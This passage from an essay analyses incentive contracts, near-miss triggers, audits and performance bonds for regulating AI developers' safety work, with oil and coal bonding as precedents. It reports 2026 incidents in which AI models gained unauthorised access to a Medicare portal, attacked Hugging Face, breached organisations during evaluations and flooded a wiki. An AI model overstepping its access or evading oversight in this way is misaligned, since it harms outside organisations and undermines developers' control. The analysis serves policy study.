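*The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) does a similar calculation for a hedge fund manager who beats the market by 8% every year. The manager is either talented or taking a hidden gamble that has about a 7.4% chance each year of wiping out the fund. An investor who starts from even odds needs about 38 years of these returns to be 95% sure that the manager is talented. The developer's record takes much longer to interpret because the yearly risks to distinguish are 0.5% and 1%, compared with zero and 7.4% for the fund manager.

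Noe and Young also explain why rewarding the absence of a disaster costs more than rewarding a discovery. In their example, a scientist has a 1% chance of making an invention after working hard and no chance otherwise. Hard work costs the scientist £10,000, so a £1 million bonus for the invention is just enough to motivate it, and the firm pays £10,000 on average. A risk manager can prevent a bank's collapse by being diligent, which also costs £10,000, but the bank would survive 99% of the time without diligence. Because diligence raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, the risk manager needs the same £1 million bonus, and a diligent one collects it every time. If the risk manager dislikes risk about as much as people in experiments do, the expected payment falls to £330,000, which is still 33 times the cost of diligence.

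A bonus can still work, because the developer decides at the start whether to make the effort. Effort raises its chance of collecting after ten years from 90.4% to 95.1%, and a large enough bonus makes those 4.7 points worth $50 million. The size of the bonus can therefore give the regulator good reason to believe that the developer is careful, but the clean record adds almost nothing. A regulator that relaxed its inspections because of ten clean years would be relying on very weak evidence.

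### Tying pay and scale to the record

Safety work at a frontier developer is probably closer to a yearly expense than to a single purchase. If the developer must spend $50 million every year to keep that year's risk at 0.5%, a bonus paid after ten years without a catastrophe has to be about $28 billion to motivate the spending. The first year's work is the hardest to motivate, because its reward is the furthest away and bad luck in any of the next nine years could still cancel it. The single bonus replaces ten yearly bonuses of $11 billion each. But if a catastrophe happens in the third year, the developer has nothing more to gain from being careful until the contract ends.

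Biais and colleagues solve the problem for a business that continues after a loss. Losses arrive at random, and effort makes them rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The payer keeps a running total of the agent's expected future pay, in today's money. Each loss must reduce that total by enough to make effort worthwhile, which for the developer is the same $10 billion as before.

In this example, the contract's total starts at $15 billion, and the developer receives nothing until it reaches $25 billion. (Both figures are invented, and the best ones depend on how profitable the business is.) As long as no loss occurs, the total grows at the developer's discount rate of 10%, plus $50 million a year to offset the average effect of losses. It reaches $25 billion after about five clean years. From then on, the developer collects $2.55 billion a year, which keeps the total constant.

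A loss reduces the total from $25 billion to $15 billion. Payments stop until the developer has had another five clean years. The business stays the same size, because the developer still has $15 billion to lose.

If a second loss follows immediately, the total falls to $5 billion. That is too little, because another loss ought to cost the developer $10 billion. The payer therefore halves the business. At half the size, the developer saves only $25 million a year by shirking, and the threat of losing $5 billion is enough to prevent it. If the second loss had come three years after the first, the total would have recovered to more than $20 billion and the business could have kept its full size. The payer shrinks the business only when the total is too small to prevent shirking at its current size, since a smaller business earns less for both sides.

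A larger business makes shirking more tempting, so the agent may expand only after a long enough clean period, unless expansion is very cheap. The agent may still expand before receiving any pay, because growth increases the total the two sides can share.

### What a licence based on the record would mean for AI

Biais and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the contract as a model, and they compare its downsizing rule to capital requirements for banks. An AI regulator could limit how many customers a developer serves, how much computing power it uses for training, or how much its systems may do without human approval. The regulator would raise the limits after a clean record and lower them after a serious incident.

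This could reduce the public money required. If a developer earns $5 billion a year at full scale, halving its business for five years would cost it nearly $10 billion in today's money. The threat also works on a company with good prospects but little cash, because the developer doesn't need to have the $10 billion already. In a fast-moving market the cost would probably be higher, because customers who leave may not return and the developer would have less revenue to spend on its next model.

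The regulator might find it hard to carry out the threat. In the model, the agent always makes the effort, so every loss is bad luck and everyone knows it. After a loss, both sides would be better off if the business continued at full size, but an agent that expected this would not make the effort. Biais and colleagues assume the payer can commit to the contract. Noe and Young doubt that a financier would really destroy a profitable asset to punish someone who was only unlucky, and a regulator would face the same doubt with hospitals and government departments among the developer's customers.

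Cutting scale also has to cut risk. Biais and colleagues assume that profits, losses and the temptation to shirk all rise in proportion to the size of the business. Halving the number of users might roughly halve everyday misuse, but it would do much less to reduce the risk that thieves copy the model from the developer's servers, or that it causes harm while the developer is using it internally. A limit on training affects only the next model, so the existing one remains as dangerous as it was.

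### If the first loss is terminal

The contract of Biais and colleagues uses losses both as information and as grounds for punishment, so it works only if both parties survive them. If the first catastrophe bankrupts the developer, the rules about suspended pay and smaller scale never apply. The developer still has a reason to be careful, because it would lose all its future pay, but the contract is then just a long-deferred bonus. Before the end, the regulator sees only a clean record, which proves very little.

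If the catastrophe also ruins the payer, more of the model's assumptions fail. Biais and colleagues assume the payer has unlimited liability and covers every loss. A government can't cover a loss larger than its country's economy, and after such a loss it may also be unable to enforce a contract.

The model also treats the frequency of losses, with and without effort, as known. Insurers can estimate how often cars crash from past crashes, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. A regulator that sets the required cut at $10 billion is therefore relying on a guess that effort halves a 1% risk. If the true risk were much lower, the cut would be too small, and decades of clean records would hardly reveal the mistake.

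A record-based licence therefore works better for serious losses that happen often enough to be counted and that both the developer and the regulator can survive.

### How a gambler imitates a skilled fund manager

A careless developer can have a clean record through luck, but people can also manufacture a good record on purpose. Foster and Young (2010) show in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that fund managers can do this, and that neither deferred bonuses nor clawbacks prevent it unless investors can see what the managers hold and how they trade.

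*The Hedge Fund Game* (2007) describes how an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one by selling insurance against an unlikely event. A manager who wants to beat the market by 10% sells options that pay out only if, say, share prices fall below a certain level. The manager picks a level that the market has at most a 9.1% chance of breaching, and invests the premiums. If prices hold up, the fund ends the year 10% ahead. If they don't, the buyers of the options take everything in the fund. The fund has at least a 38.6% chance of surviving ten years, and until it collapses its returns are identical to those of a manager who really can beat the market by 10% a year.

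Deferral does little to discourage this. Suppose the fund starts with $100 million and the manager must wait ten years for a bonus of 20% of the excess return. Foster and Young put the expected bonus at $43.3 million, but this seems to be what the manager collects if the fund survives. Multiplying it by the chance of survival gives about $16.7 million, still a large sum for someone with no skill. The manager also earns yearly management fees. The false gains compound over the decade, which offsets much of the growing chance of collapse. Noe and Young find that for a gamble with a 5% yearly risk, one bonus after five years is slightly larger than five yearly bonuses combined.

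Making managers put money in escrow doesn't separate the two types either. If the deposit is $10 million, skilled managers give up the $15.9 million above the market return that they could have earned by investing it for ten years. They therefore need a fee of more than $15.9 million to accept the contract. Imitators have a 61.4% chance of losing the $10 million and a 38.6% chance of earning the fee, so they also need a fee of more than $15.9 million. Any penalty that keeps out risk-neutral imitators therefore keeps out skilled managers too.

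*Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) provides some evidence that funds do earn money this way. It reports that funds that lose value when the risk of extreme losses is high earn over 6% a year more than funds protected against it, which is consistent with the higher-earning funds selling disaster insurance. This doesn't show that their managers are unskilled or intend to deceive anyone. Foster and Young think intent hardly matters, since a manager who sincerely mistakes luck for talent does investors the same damage.

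### How far the argument carries over to AI

A careless AI developer can imitate a careful one without using financial options. It can skip safety work, save the money and release its model earlier, which immediately helps its revenue and reputation while the added risk stays hidden. Its imitation is also likely to last longer than the fund manager's, because with a yearly risk of 1% it has a 90% chance of keeping a clean record for ten years.

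The argument about escrow doesn't apply to AI developers, because it depends on the skilled manager being able to earn more than the imitator on the same $10 million. Being careful about safety doesn't make a developer better at investing its deposit. A $10 billion bond ties up the same capital for a careful developer as for a careless one, but the careless one expects to forfeit twice as much. A bond can therefore favour careful developers, although the difference is small compared with the cost of tying up the money.

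Foster and Young are also trying to screen out people who lack a talent, which no bonus can give them, whereas a developer can decide to do more safety work. Deferred payment may therefore still work for AI, even if a careless developer would collect 90% of the time, as long as the bonus is large enough to make the developer want to be careful. The mimicry argument still implies that careless developers will collect much of the money, and that nobody can use the payments to tell which developers were careless.

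More worryingly, a developer, like a fund manager, can change the kind of risk it takes. If a contract penalises incidents within five years, the developer could delay its riskiest release until the sixth. If the contract counts incidents without regard to their severity, the developer could concentrate on preventing frequent, embarrassing incidents and neglect rare, severe ones. Its record would improve while the chance of catastrophe stayed the same or rose. Hoffmann and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent a single choice between high and low effort, and Biais and colleagues by allowing only one kind of loss.

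Foster and Young's remedy is transparency, which is harder to apply to AI. An investor who can see a fund's options can estimate the chance of a collapse from their market prices. An inspector with full access to a developer's models, test results and security arrangements has no formula for calculating the probability of catastrophe from them. Noe and Young doubt that even well-informed outsiders can tell a diligent risk analyst from one who follows the procedures without care, and they would rely more on professional ethics and supervision than on incentive pay.

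An inspection can be better than waiting even if it isn't very accurate. If careful developers pass an audit 95% of the time and careless ones pass 50% of the time, one pass is as informative as 127 clean years. A regulator that paid only after a pass and one clean year could motivate the $50 million effort with a bonus of about $122 million instead of $11 billion, provided careless developers couldn't learn to pass without doing the work.

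## What could trigger payment before a catastrophe happens?

Audits and counts of near misses (events that could have caused severe harm but did not) give a regulator evidence about a developer's work before a catastrophe happens. If the same $50 million of yearly effort cuts the chance of a reportable near miss from 50% to 25%, the stake needs to be only $50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million, compared with $10 billion in the catastrophe example.

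A developer with $4 billion can afford to lose $200 million, so limited liability no longer weakens its incentive to be safe. Both sides also survive a near miss and can pay what they owe afterwards. A careful developer would collect a yearly bonus of $200 million in three years out of four, or $150 million a year on average. Of that, $100 million is rent, far less than the $9.9 billion in the catastrophe version.

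Counting near misses also gives the regulator more evidence about whether the developer is careful. Each year without a near miss multiplies the odds that it is careful by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so eight clean years raise the probability from 50% to 96%. When the regulator counted only catastrophes, reaching 95% took 584 clean years. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of counting near misses, because even a careful developer has only a 10% chance of eight clean years in a row, and each year with a near miss halves the odds that it is careful. With a typical mix of good and bad years, a careful developer would need roughly 22 years to reach 95%, compared with about 1,900 if the regulator counted only catastrophes.

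### Do the same precautions prevent both?

Tying payment to near misses reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the work that prevents near misses also prevents catastrophes. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on fixing its most frequent failures, which would halve the chance of a near miss without affecting the risk of catastrophe. It could instead spend the money on protecting its models from theft, which would halve the risk of catastrophe but leave the chance of a near miss at 50%. A $200 million stake on near misses would pay for the first project but give the developer no reason to start the second. If both projects need the same engineers, the stake could make a catastrophe more likely.

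Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, is a well-known example of a company that rewarded safety using the wrong measure. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Executives' bonuses that year depended partly on two safety statistics, the rate of recordable injuries and a score for how severe the year's incidents could have been. The company did well on both. In its 2011 statement to shareholders, Transocean called 2010 the "best year in safety performance" in its history, and the executives received safety bonuses. After public criticism, they gave the money to a memorial fund for the victims' families.

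An injury rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and crushed fingers across a whole fleet, so one explosion barely moves it. Measures that reduce it, such as handrails and gloves, don't stop a well from blowing out. Transocean's second statistic was meant to capture potential severity, as a near-miss count does, but it didn't help either. The bonuses may have had nothing to do with the explosion. But a formula that pays for a good year after 11 deaths needs at least an override that cancels the bonus after a catastrophe, whatever the other numbers are.

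A regulator could let smaller AI incidents trigger payment, but only if they share a cause with the catastrophes it fears. A shared cause is more plausible when a model gets into outside computer systems during a test than when a chatbot insults a customer, because the first model has escaped controls that would also have to hold in a much worse case. The regulator would still have to guess which incidents share a cause with a catastrophe.

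### Six possible triggers

Events other than near misses and audits could also trigger payment. The table compares six triggers by how soon they can fire, how they go wrong and how a developer could manipulate them.

| Trigger | How soon it can fire | Main source of error | How a developer could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Days after someone discovers it | Luck, and differences in how hard developers look | Monitor less, or describe the event as minor |
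| Audit finding | On a date the regulator chooses | The auditor overlooks thin work | Prepare for the test, or hire a lenient auditor |
| Breach of a published safety framework | When someone compares conduct with the text | A developer can keep every promise in a weak framework | Promise little, in vague terms |
| Measured event, such as losses above a fixed sum | Days or weeks after the event | Most careless work never causes an event that large | Dispute that its model was the cause |
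| Court finding | Years after the harm | Few cases reach a judgment | Settle out of court |
| Expert forecast | Before any incident | Experts can all make the same mistake | Withhold information, or collude with other respondents |

A developer's breach of its own published framework could trigger payment, and such frameworks already exist. OpenAI (2026) issued its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. But because developers write these documents themselves, a large penalty for breaking them would mainly encourage less demanding ones. Penalties are currently small. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers in California risk up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a required document,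 make materially false statements about compliance or fail to report an incident.

Measured events are the hardest trigger to manipulate, which is why some catastrophe bonds use them. But they rarely occur, which brings back the problem of the $10 billion stake. Court findings probably come closest to establishing whether a developer was careless, but they arrive too late to release or forfeit money on any normal schedule, even if courts began to award damages for near misses.

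### The incidents of 2026 as tests

Several AI developers had incidents in 2026 that a contract might have counted as near misses. No money depended on the incidents, but they show how near-miss triggers might have worked.

A payment trigger would have fired very late when an internal OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The model gained access on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of the company's training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address intended for tip-offs from the public. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

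OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find out and another 29 to tell the agency, and the news took nine more to reach the top of government. An escrow contract that ended on 30 June, or even on 31 August, would have paid OpenAI in full. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

The first report also understated the severity. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a later statement in which OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, though no individual patient records. A contractual penalty based on the developer's first account would have been too low.

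The same statement covered three other Australian bodies. At one, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the downloaded material seems to have been public. At another, OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. A contract would have to specify whether these incidents count as one near miss, two or four.

In July, the trigger would have fired faster because the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. For four days, the attack was public but no developer could have been charged for it. A team at OpenAI had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't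 know how significant those signs were. A contract that rewarded staff for passing on such signs might have been more useful than one that charged the developer for the attack.

Both cases involved models that OpenAI was using only internally, so a contract that counted incidents with released products would have missed them.

California's SB 53 also did not apply to the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), so a bond that used the statute's definition of a critical safety incident would not have triggered payment. A federal bill introduced in June, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has a broader definition. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), it would cover models that try to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, and developers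 would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. If the bill had been in force and had covered the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 19 August, three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia.

OpenAI wasn't the only developer affected. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that this happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened. The contract also has to specify whether the developer pays if another company sets up a faulty test.

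SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and published a report. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had never publicly disclosed the episode. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that later in September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them. One of the six dated from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it, so money that depends on a year without incidents should probably stay in escrow for at least another year.

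With this many incidents, a yes-or-no trigger is a bad design. A developer that loses its $200 million in February has nothing more to lose until January. A charge for each incident avoids this and can be much smaller. If $50 million of effort cut the number of near misses from ten a year to five, a charge of $10 million each would be enough to justify the effort.

### The incentive to conceal

The main objection to near-miss triggers is that they reward developers for hiding near misses, or for never finding them. For example, OpenAI has promised to disclose incidents even if they harmed nobody, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), but it might not have made that promise if each disclosure had cost it $200 million.

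Take hiding first. Let *S* be the charge for a near miss that the developer reports, *H* the charge for one that it hides and others expose, and *d* the chance of exposure. The developer does better by reporting if

*S* ≤ *d* × *H*.

If *S* is $200 million and outsiders expose one hidden near miss in five, *H* must be at least $1 billion. A reporting duty with weak penalties falls far short of that. If a developer caught hiding a near miss owed the $200 million plus California's maximum penalty of $1 million, reporting would cost it less than hiding only if the chance of exposure were above 99.5%.

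The usual answer is to treat self-reported events more lightly, but the regulator can't do this by lowering *S*. If a reported near miss cost only $50 million, halving the chance of one would save the developer $12.5 million a year, and it wouldn't spend $50 million to do that. The regulator has to keep *S* at $200 million and make concealment more expensive. This stops working when the chance of exposure is too low. If it were 4%, *H* would have to be $5 billion, which a developer with $4 billion couldn't pay.

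Rewards for whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure. If they raised it from 20% to 50%, *H* could fall from $1 billion to $400 million. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets them sue, but protection is a weaker motive to report than a share of the penalty. If the share is large, though, an employee might wait to report a small problem until it grows and the penalty is larger. Whistleblowers can also reveal only what somebody at the company knows, and the tabled documents contain no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for the first 54 days.

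A developer may also never find some of its near misses. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but the statutory text published by Counsel Stack counts those days from when the developer discovers it, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. A near-miss charge can even favour such a developer over a more careful rival. For example, a careful developer with a 25% yearly chance of a near miss and monitoring that catches 90% of them would report one in 22.5% of years. A careless developer with a 50% chance and monitoring that catches 30% would report one in only 15% of years, and would look safer.

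I don't think near-miss charges can work without a separate duty to monitor, which inspectors can check even when nothing has gone wrong. Chen reports that OpenAI wants a similar duty added to California's SB 53, which would require developers to monitor for breaches of other organisations' security. A regulator could also stop charging for reported near misses, use the reports only as information, and base payments on audits of monitoring and safety work. Developers would then have less reason to hide incidents, but the money at stake would depend on the quality of the auditors.

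Victims may not disclose everything either. While Services Australia was investigating, one of its officials planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. In California, the public can't obtain developers' incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The reports go to the governor and legislators, sometimes with trade secrets removed, and the state will start publishing its own report on incidents in 2027. A state agency could administer a bond using confidential reports, but private investors or a surety would need access to them.

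### Paying the people who check

If money depends on an audit, how the auditor is paid also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe development. In the main example, good methods cost one unit more per company and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor methods never catch one. The companies see which kind of regulator they face and then decide how safe to be. The interesting cases are those where a company would cut corners under a poor regulator but behave safely under a good one.

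Suppose the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. A regulator that invests in good methods makes the companies behave, so it catches nobody and loses the one unit it spent. A regulator that doesn't invest also catches nobody, but spends nothing. All regulators therefore end up with poor methods, and the companies cut corners.

Bova and colleagues instead propose paying every regulator a fixed sum *g* and taking it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. A good regulator keeps the payment, because the companies behave and it misses nothing, and earns *g* − 1 after spending 1 on good methods. A poor one earns nothing. Investing is therefore worthwhile if *g* is greater than 1. In simulations with *g* at 1.2, many regulators, but not all, choose good methods. Without the threat of recovery, the payment gives regulators no added reason to invest, because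 good and poor ones both receive it.

The scheme is a clawback on auditors and, like other clawbacks, it depends on failures being discovered. The payoffs assume that the government eventually discovers every unsafe company that a regulator missed. If it discovers only a fraction *m* of them, a poor regulator keeps *g* × (1 − *m*) on average, and investing is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than 1/*m*. At a discovery rate of 10%, the government would have to pay more than ten units to motivate one unit of work. Rare discovery therefore weakens the incentive for regulators in the same way that the rarity of catastrophes weakens it for companies.

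Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies, and they list collusion and regulatory capture as obstacles. They also warn that regulators may not want to be in a business where one missed problem could ruin them. Larger payments may also lead regulators to slow companies down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed. The result about bounties is still useful even if the numbers aren't, because paying auditors for each violation they find is an obvious idea, and it fails for a reason that is easy to miss. Bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations.

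### Paying on what experts expect

An expert forecast can trigger payment without an incident, so there is no incident to conceal. This is the appeal of Trout's fee on large training runs. The US government already had a cruder version for nuclear power, charging operators an indemnity fee equal to the plant's maximum power output times a fixed number. Trout points out that this fee can't have encouraged operators to take any precaution other than choosing a smaller plant.

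Trout would score answers to the survey behind the fee with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for rewarding honesty that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Suppose the question is whether a training run has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Respondents answer yes or no and also predict how many others will say yes. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, "yes" was more common than predicted, and everyone who gave that answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. "No" was less common than predicted, at 60% instead of 75%, and scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

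The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more yes answers than the average respondent predicts. To that expert, "yes" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common, so answering honestly gives the best expected score. The same reasoning leads an expert who thinks the risk is low to answer no.

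Trout notes that a developer may gain more from a low fee than from a good survey score, unless the government greatly raises the survey rewards. The government could instead ignore each developer's answer about its own fee. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, although each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily and give whistleblowers modest rewards. Participants would also be forbidden to survey experts themselves just beforehand, because they could then predict the answers without relying on their own knowledge. The available studies agree with the theory, but Trout concedes that the method needs more empirical tests.

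The scoring rewards honesty, not accuracy, so if experts sincerely share a mistake, the fee will be wrong and they will still earn their rewards. The fee also depends on how the survey is worded. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If that alone set the fee, two developers with equally large models would pay the same however careful they were, just as two nuclear plants with the same output did. To reward effort, the survey has to cover each developer separately, and the independent experts then need to know what happens inside each one. They would probably depend on the same audits and incident reports as everyone else.

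The fee also depends on how much damage a disaster would do, which Trout would have a government agency estimate. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose estimating the damage from AI catastrophes through an exercise like the one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Insurers know what a long power cut or a failure of cloud services costs, whatever causes it, so their estimates could help set the damage figure in Trout's fee. They would not measure how much a particular developer's safety work lowers the chance of the disaster.

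## Have performance bonds made dangerous industries safer?

Regulators of oil wells and mines have required performance bonds for decades. The best evidence comes from Texas, where a requirement that began in 2002 drove out many of the smallest oil companies, and abandoned wells and blowouts became much rarer. Elsewhere, regulators have often set bonds so low, or exempted so many companies, that an operator lost little by abandoning a site.

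### How a well bond works

To get the permit they need, Texas oil and gas operators must give the state cash, a bond or a letter of credit as security that they will plug their wells, as the lawyer John McFarland explains. Under section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, a bond can cover one well or, as a "blanket bond", many. On federal land, a 1920 law requires an adequate bond before drilling starts, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026).

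When a well stops producing, the operator plugs it, removes the equipment, and reshapes and replants the site. The regulator releases the bond if the work is satisfactory, but spends it on the clean-up if the operator abandons the well or goes bankrupt. Coal regulators release bonds in stages. They release up to 60% once the company has refilled and regraded the land, and the last part only after plants have grown there for years.

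An operator is sure to lose its bond if it abandons a well and sure to get the bond back if it plugs the well. The bond therefore only has to match the cost of the work, so a $100,000 plugging job needs a $100,000 bond. In the earlier example of a rare AI catastrophe, the stake had to be 200 times the cost.

Sureties can demand collateral from risky applicants or refuse them. An operator with neither a surety nor cash can't drill, so the surety's decision screens operators.

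Sureties can also turn away harmless companies. The head of M&K Oil told Cowboy State Daily (*Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool*, 2026) that the company had tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond but found nobody willing to underwrite it, so it posted the full sum in cash. The refusals may have had little to do with M&K's wells. At a premium of, say, 3%, a surety would earn $750 a year from the bond, which would hardly pay for a proper review of the company.

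### The Texas requirement

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies what happened when Texas extended its bond requirement to all operators, under a law passed in June 2001 that took effect in March 2002. A fifth of producers had yearly revenue below about $27,000, and two-fifths had less than about $86,000, in 2010 dollars, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*. An operator with fewer than ten wells must post $25,000, according to *Texas Oil and Gas Operations Blanket Performance Bond*, a page by a bond seller, and McFarland dates the bond amounts to 1991. For the smallest producers, the bond was therefore about as large as a year's revenue, although a surety would ask for only part of it upfront.

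Operators in Texas renew their licences once a year, in a month that the state assigns. Each one had to post a bond at its first renewal after the law took effect, so the deadlines ran from March 2002 to February 2003. In September 2002, for example, Boomhower could compare operators that already had bonds with operators that didn't yet need them, while both faced the same oil price. Operators with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases.

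The share of companies leaving the industry rose sharply in the year of the change, but only among smaller companies. The table gives yearly exit rates for companies that were producing before 1997, with each year running from March to February.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (bonds phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
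| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Output at the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5% when they became subject to the requirement. Boomhower found no clear drop when companies renewed their licences in the three years before or the three years after. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of companies, 12.8% of high-quality leases changed operator in the year the requirement began to apply, compared with a normal 3.9%. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

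Before the change, companies that left the industry abandoned about 0.08 unplugged wells for every lease they operated. Afterward they abandoned about 0.025, and the total number of these "orphaned" wells fell from about 16 a month to three. With companies weighted by their number of leases, the rate of orphaning fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest 80% of companies. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% at the smaller companies. Well blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

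These environmental results are less secure than the output result because they compare Texas before and after the change and don't use the staggered renewals. For violations and blowouts, the comparison is between the periods before and after June 2001, when the law passed. Boomhower checked the other rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

Comparing Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives a similar increase in exits and a 51% fall in blowouts, though the uncertainty range for blowouts runs from a 5% fall to almost none remaining. It seems credible that blowouts fell, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

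The difference between small and large companies is what one would expect if small ones had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage. Large companies already had plenty to lose, so a bond changed little for them. But small companies would feel any new expense most, so the expense of the bond could also explain the difference. Stronger evidence comes from the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), which found that the small companies with the worst environmental records left the market. It also found that practices improved.

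The bond's formal purpose was to pay for plugging wells, but blowouts fell too, probably in part because careless drillers left. The American Economic Association also describes insurers setting premiums according to a driller's safety history, which would give the remaining drillers a reason to avoid accidents that the bond didn't cover.

### Bonds too small to matter

Until September 2026, an operator on New Mexico's state land could cover hundreds of wells with a bond of $10,000 to $25,000, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Plugging one abandoned well tends to cost at least $100,000. An operator with 100 wells and a $25,000 bond therefore had $250 at stake per well, and would typically have saved at least $99,750 per well by abandoning the wells instead of plugging them.

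The State Land Office has raised the minimum bond to $150,000, its first increase in 40 years. That still may not be enough to plug a single well. The legislature's finance committee estimated that plugging 1,400 identified wells could cost $700 million to $1.6 billion, an average of at least $500,000 each. Industry groups dispute the office's authority to raise the minimum, and the office has asked a court to confirm it.

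Federal bond requirements have changed with the party in power. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling* that the Biden administration raised one type of onshore bond by 1,900% and that the Trump administration has moved to lower the requirements again.

Companies can also transfer an old well to an owner with less to lose. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) track hundreds of thousands of US well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. After the transfer, the wells produce about as much as similar wells that were not transferred, but their owners are less likely to plug them. A sale can be efficient if the buyer is better at running old wells, but this pattern suggests that some buyers are also better able to avoid paying for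 plugging.

In principle, bankruptcy doesn't cancel a company's duty to clean up. The research group IEEFA points out that US law gives this duty high priority over other debts. That priority helps only if the company has assets left. A researcher quoted in DeSmog's *Faltering Oil and Gas Firms Are Leaving a Multi-billion Dollar Cleanup Bill* warns that state regulators may be "first in line when there is nothing there."

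### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

The US surface mining law of 1977 lets regulators accept a "self-bond" from a coal company with strong enough finances. The company promises to pay for restoring the land without posting cash or hiring a surety. This saves money while the company is healthy, but regulators lose the guarantee if the company fails.

Three of the largest US coal producers filed for bankruptcy within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together, they had well over $1 billion in self-bonds. Wyoming held about $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds and accepted a priority claim of up to $61 million during the bankruptcy. The state could have insisted that Alpha replace the bonds in full, but that might have closed the mines whose revenue was supposed to pay for the restoration.

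Arch and Peabody survived and replaced their self-bonds with guarantees from third parties, so the public did not have to pay the whole sum. But the regulators had found themselves without security just when they needed it. Unfinished restoration is not limited to these three companies. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes dozens of "zombie" mines in Kentucky and a century of companies trying to avoid clean-up while regulators tried to make them pay for it. An AI regulator would be accepting a self-bond if it took a developer's high valuation as security.

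### The dispute over offshore bonds

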